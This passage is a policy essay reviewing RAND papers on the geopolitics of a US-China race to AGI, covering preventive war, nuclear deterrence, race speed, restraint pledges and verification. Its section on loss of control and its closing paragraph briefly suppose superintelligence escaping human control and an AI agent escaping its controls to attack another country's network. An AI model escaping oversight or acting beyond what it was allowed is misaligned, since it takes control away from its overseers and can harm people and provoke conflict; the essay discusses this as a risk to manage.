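Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is about 87%. If the attacker's chance for each weapon rises to 99.9%, the chance that at least one survives is still about 18%. In reality, a single flaw in the defender's communications might disable many weapons together, but the attacker could not be sure of this beforehand.

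If Fearon is right, the case for preventive war is weaker, because the state that is behind has less to fear from its rival's AGI, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival remains extremely dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent than gorillas would be at predicting how humans might defeat them. A threat can be likely even when it is hard to imagine. This is a fair reason to be less confident, but it gives no particular reason to expect a disarming attack to work.

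Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the facts may matter less than what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly fears that a rival is about to acquire the means for a disarming strike may attack to prevent it. Past cases support this view. Saddam Hussein, for example, seems to have invaded Kuwait partly because he believed in an American plot that did not exist.

It is harder to say what leaders do when they are unsure. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract that draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, says that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a vague danger. The United States held back in 1964, when it was unsure about China's nuclear sites, but invaded Iraq in 2003 while unsure about that country's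 weapons. Iraq was much weaker than China, which suggests that uncertainty restrains a government more when an attack would be dangerous anyway.

### When a nuclear power might attack anyway

Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over research that looks harmless.

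They nevertheless think that a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The comparison is also a little reassuring, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a bargain. However, American aircraft could watch the Soviet Union remove its missiles, while a state that promised to stop an AI project would find it much harder to prove that it had.

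A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Faster automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. One side may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has broken into its military networks. The race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

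The third risk in the paper's title is that people lose control of superintelligence. This could give a rival another reason to attack. A government may be able to promise not to use its AI to dominate others, but it cannot make that promise for an AI it does not control.

The same danger gives both countries a reason to slow down, because neither would benefit from an AI that escaped. Root (2026) models the race using game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study. In the model, shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could make it possible for the players to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous AI. Whether the two countries would cooperate in practice depends on how seriously their governments take those risks and whether each expects the other to slow down.

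### Whether a faster race would be safer

Two papers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about the effect of a faster race. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states do not know how far their rivals have got. She argues that a faster and more open race could shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. She also thinks AGI could help governments make better predictions and avoid misunderstandings.

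Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself the problem, because companies and governments that are afraid of losing cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027, which would make cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons easier to carry out. He warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

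Both effects could be real, so their sizes matter. If a slow race lasts ten years with a 1% chance of attack each year, the total risk is about 10%. If a faster race lasts three years, the total risk is about 6% with a 2% yearly chance and about 12% with a 4% yearly chance. Kreps is right only if the increase in yearly risk does not outweigh the benefit of a shorter race.

Brundage has the stronger case on preventive war, because a faster race leaves less time for a series of small bargains. Kreps's proposal requires openness as well as speed, and racing states have good reasons to keep secrets. But Kreps is probably right that a long period of suspicion is also dangerous, since Iraq's supposed weapons programmes worried American leaders for more than a decade before the 2003 invasion.

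### How an AI programme differs from a bomb programme

Most of the evidence on preventive attacks against a technology comes from nuclear programmes, so the argument about AGI relies heavily on the comparison.

| | Nuclear programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reactors are easy to find, but centrifuges can be hidden | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to observe |
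| Concentration | Often a few essential sites | A few chip factories, but many data centres in a leading country |
| What survives an attack | Knowledge, and sometimes enriched uranium | Knowledge, and any copies of trained models |
| Recovery | Usually years | Perhaps weeks or months with spare computing power, much longer without it |

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to monitor than nuclear technology, which has distinctive equipment and relatively few uses. Civilian and military AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell the two apart.

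An attack delays an AI project less if the project can use many data centres. If all its computing power were at one site and an attacker destroyed it, the project might have to wait years for a replacement. Suppose instead that the project needs ten months of work at ten equal sites, and the attacker destroys two before the work begins. If the project can spread its work over the other eight, it takes 12.5 months instead of ten. An attack after the model is complete would achieve even less, because engineers can store a copy on ordinary disks.

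A country that cannot easily buy new chips would take longer to recover from an attack on its data centres. American export controls may therefore make an attack on Chinese data centres more effective than an attack on American ones. A strike on chip factories would affect future projects more than current ones, because existing chips would keep working.

The biggest difference from the nuclear cases is that an attack on American or Chinese AI would hit a country that can already destroy the attacker's cities. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in countries that had no nuclear weapons, and the United States decided against attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes even before those countries had tested a bomb. The nuclear record therefore suggests that open attacks are unlikely, although it is weaker evidence about covert sabotage. The Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's centrifuges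 without starting a war, and a similar attack on an AI project might be hard even to notice.

The comparison with nuclear weapons could also understate the danger. A few nuclear weapons mainly protect their owner from attack, and the United States could tolerate a Soviet or Chinese bomb because it had bombs too. If leaders believed that AGI would let its owner disarm everyone else, they could not rely on deterrence and might accept risks that nobody took to stop a nuclear programme.

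### Making an attack less attractive

According to Mueller, a state can discourage a preventive attack by making it less likely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or giving its rival a better alternative. A threat to retaliate is credible against bombing but works poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

A state can make its AI programme harder to destroy by spreading computing power across several protected sites, as the RAND study suggests. But a rival may strike before the sites are ready, and will find hidden ones alarming. A network of known data centres in different places would add little secrecy and still be hard to destroy. The United Arab Emirates is considering a similar plan to protect its data centres from Iran.

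In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a broader policy of resilience, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win it or slow it down. A state that can survive losing the race has less reason to start a war to prevent a loss. The strategy would not help much if AGI gave the winner an overwhelming advantage.

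### Promises of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They claim only that governments should weigh restraint against other policies, not that it is the best one.

They describe two main difficulties. The first is that a government with good reason to keep a promise today may have little reason to keep it after AGI has changed the balance of power. Suppose an aggressive US government valued dominating its rivals at 500 units and the reputation it would lose by breaking its word at 20. It would gladly make the promise and break it later. American voters might not punish it, and weaker countries would have few ways to do so. The second difficulty is that governments change. China might trust one president's intentions but not the next's, and gaining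 great power might change either president's intentions.

Reassurance is easier if rivals have doubts about AGI. Suppose China thinks each of three things has a 50% chance of being true: a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is on track to get one, and it would use it to threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If China would attack only above 10%, the United States does not need to prove that it is harmless. Reducing China's estimate of American hostility from 50% to 25% lowers the combined chance to about 6%. But if China were sure of the first two, the United States would have to bring China's estimate of its hostility below 10%.

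Patell and Guest list several measures, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They also discuss measures that would make domination difficult or impossible. Such limits would be more convincing than promises, but some of them depend on technology that does not exist yet. A rival would also need a way to check that the United States had not removed the restrictions.

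The government would have to make the promise, even though private companies build the AI. China may not see much difference between the government and these companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests by making a very destructive war less likely, though some American politicians would call it a concession to China. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

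### Verification and the talks between the United States and China

There is broad agreement in the RAND collection that traditional arms control would not work well for AGI. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware or marks that others can check. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if members got access to government contracts and large markets.

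This could make military AI easier to regulate, but it does not deal with the main fear behind preventive war. A rival would be alarmed by a system that could do almost any intellectual work, even if it were labelled civilian. To reassure the rival, a state would have to show how capable its best systems were and how fast they were improving. Stokes wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for advanced systems, which would be a start. A data centre's chip count and electricity use are probably easier to check than a model's abilities, but they become less informative if researchers find ways to do more with less computing power.

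The United States and China made some progress on AI diplomacy in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After the two leaders met again in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

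An incident channel could prevent some mistakes. If an AI agent from one country escaped its controls and attacked a network in the other, the two governments could discuss whether anyone had ordered the attack before deciding how to respond. But a channel does not limit what either country builds or let the other inspect it. A government that feared a sudden and decisive American or Chinese lead would still need some other reason to believe that its rival would not gain that lead or would not exploit it.
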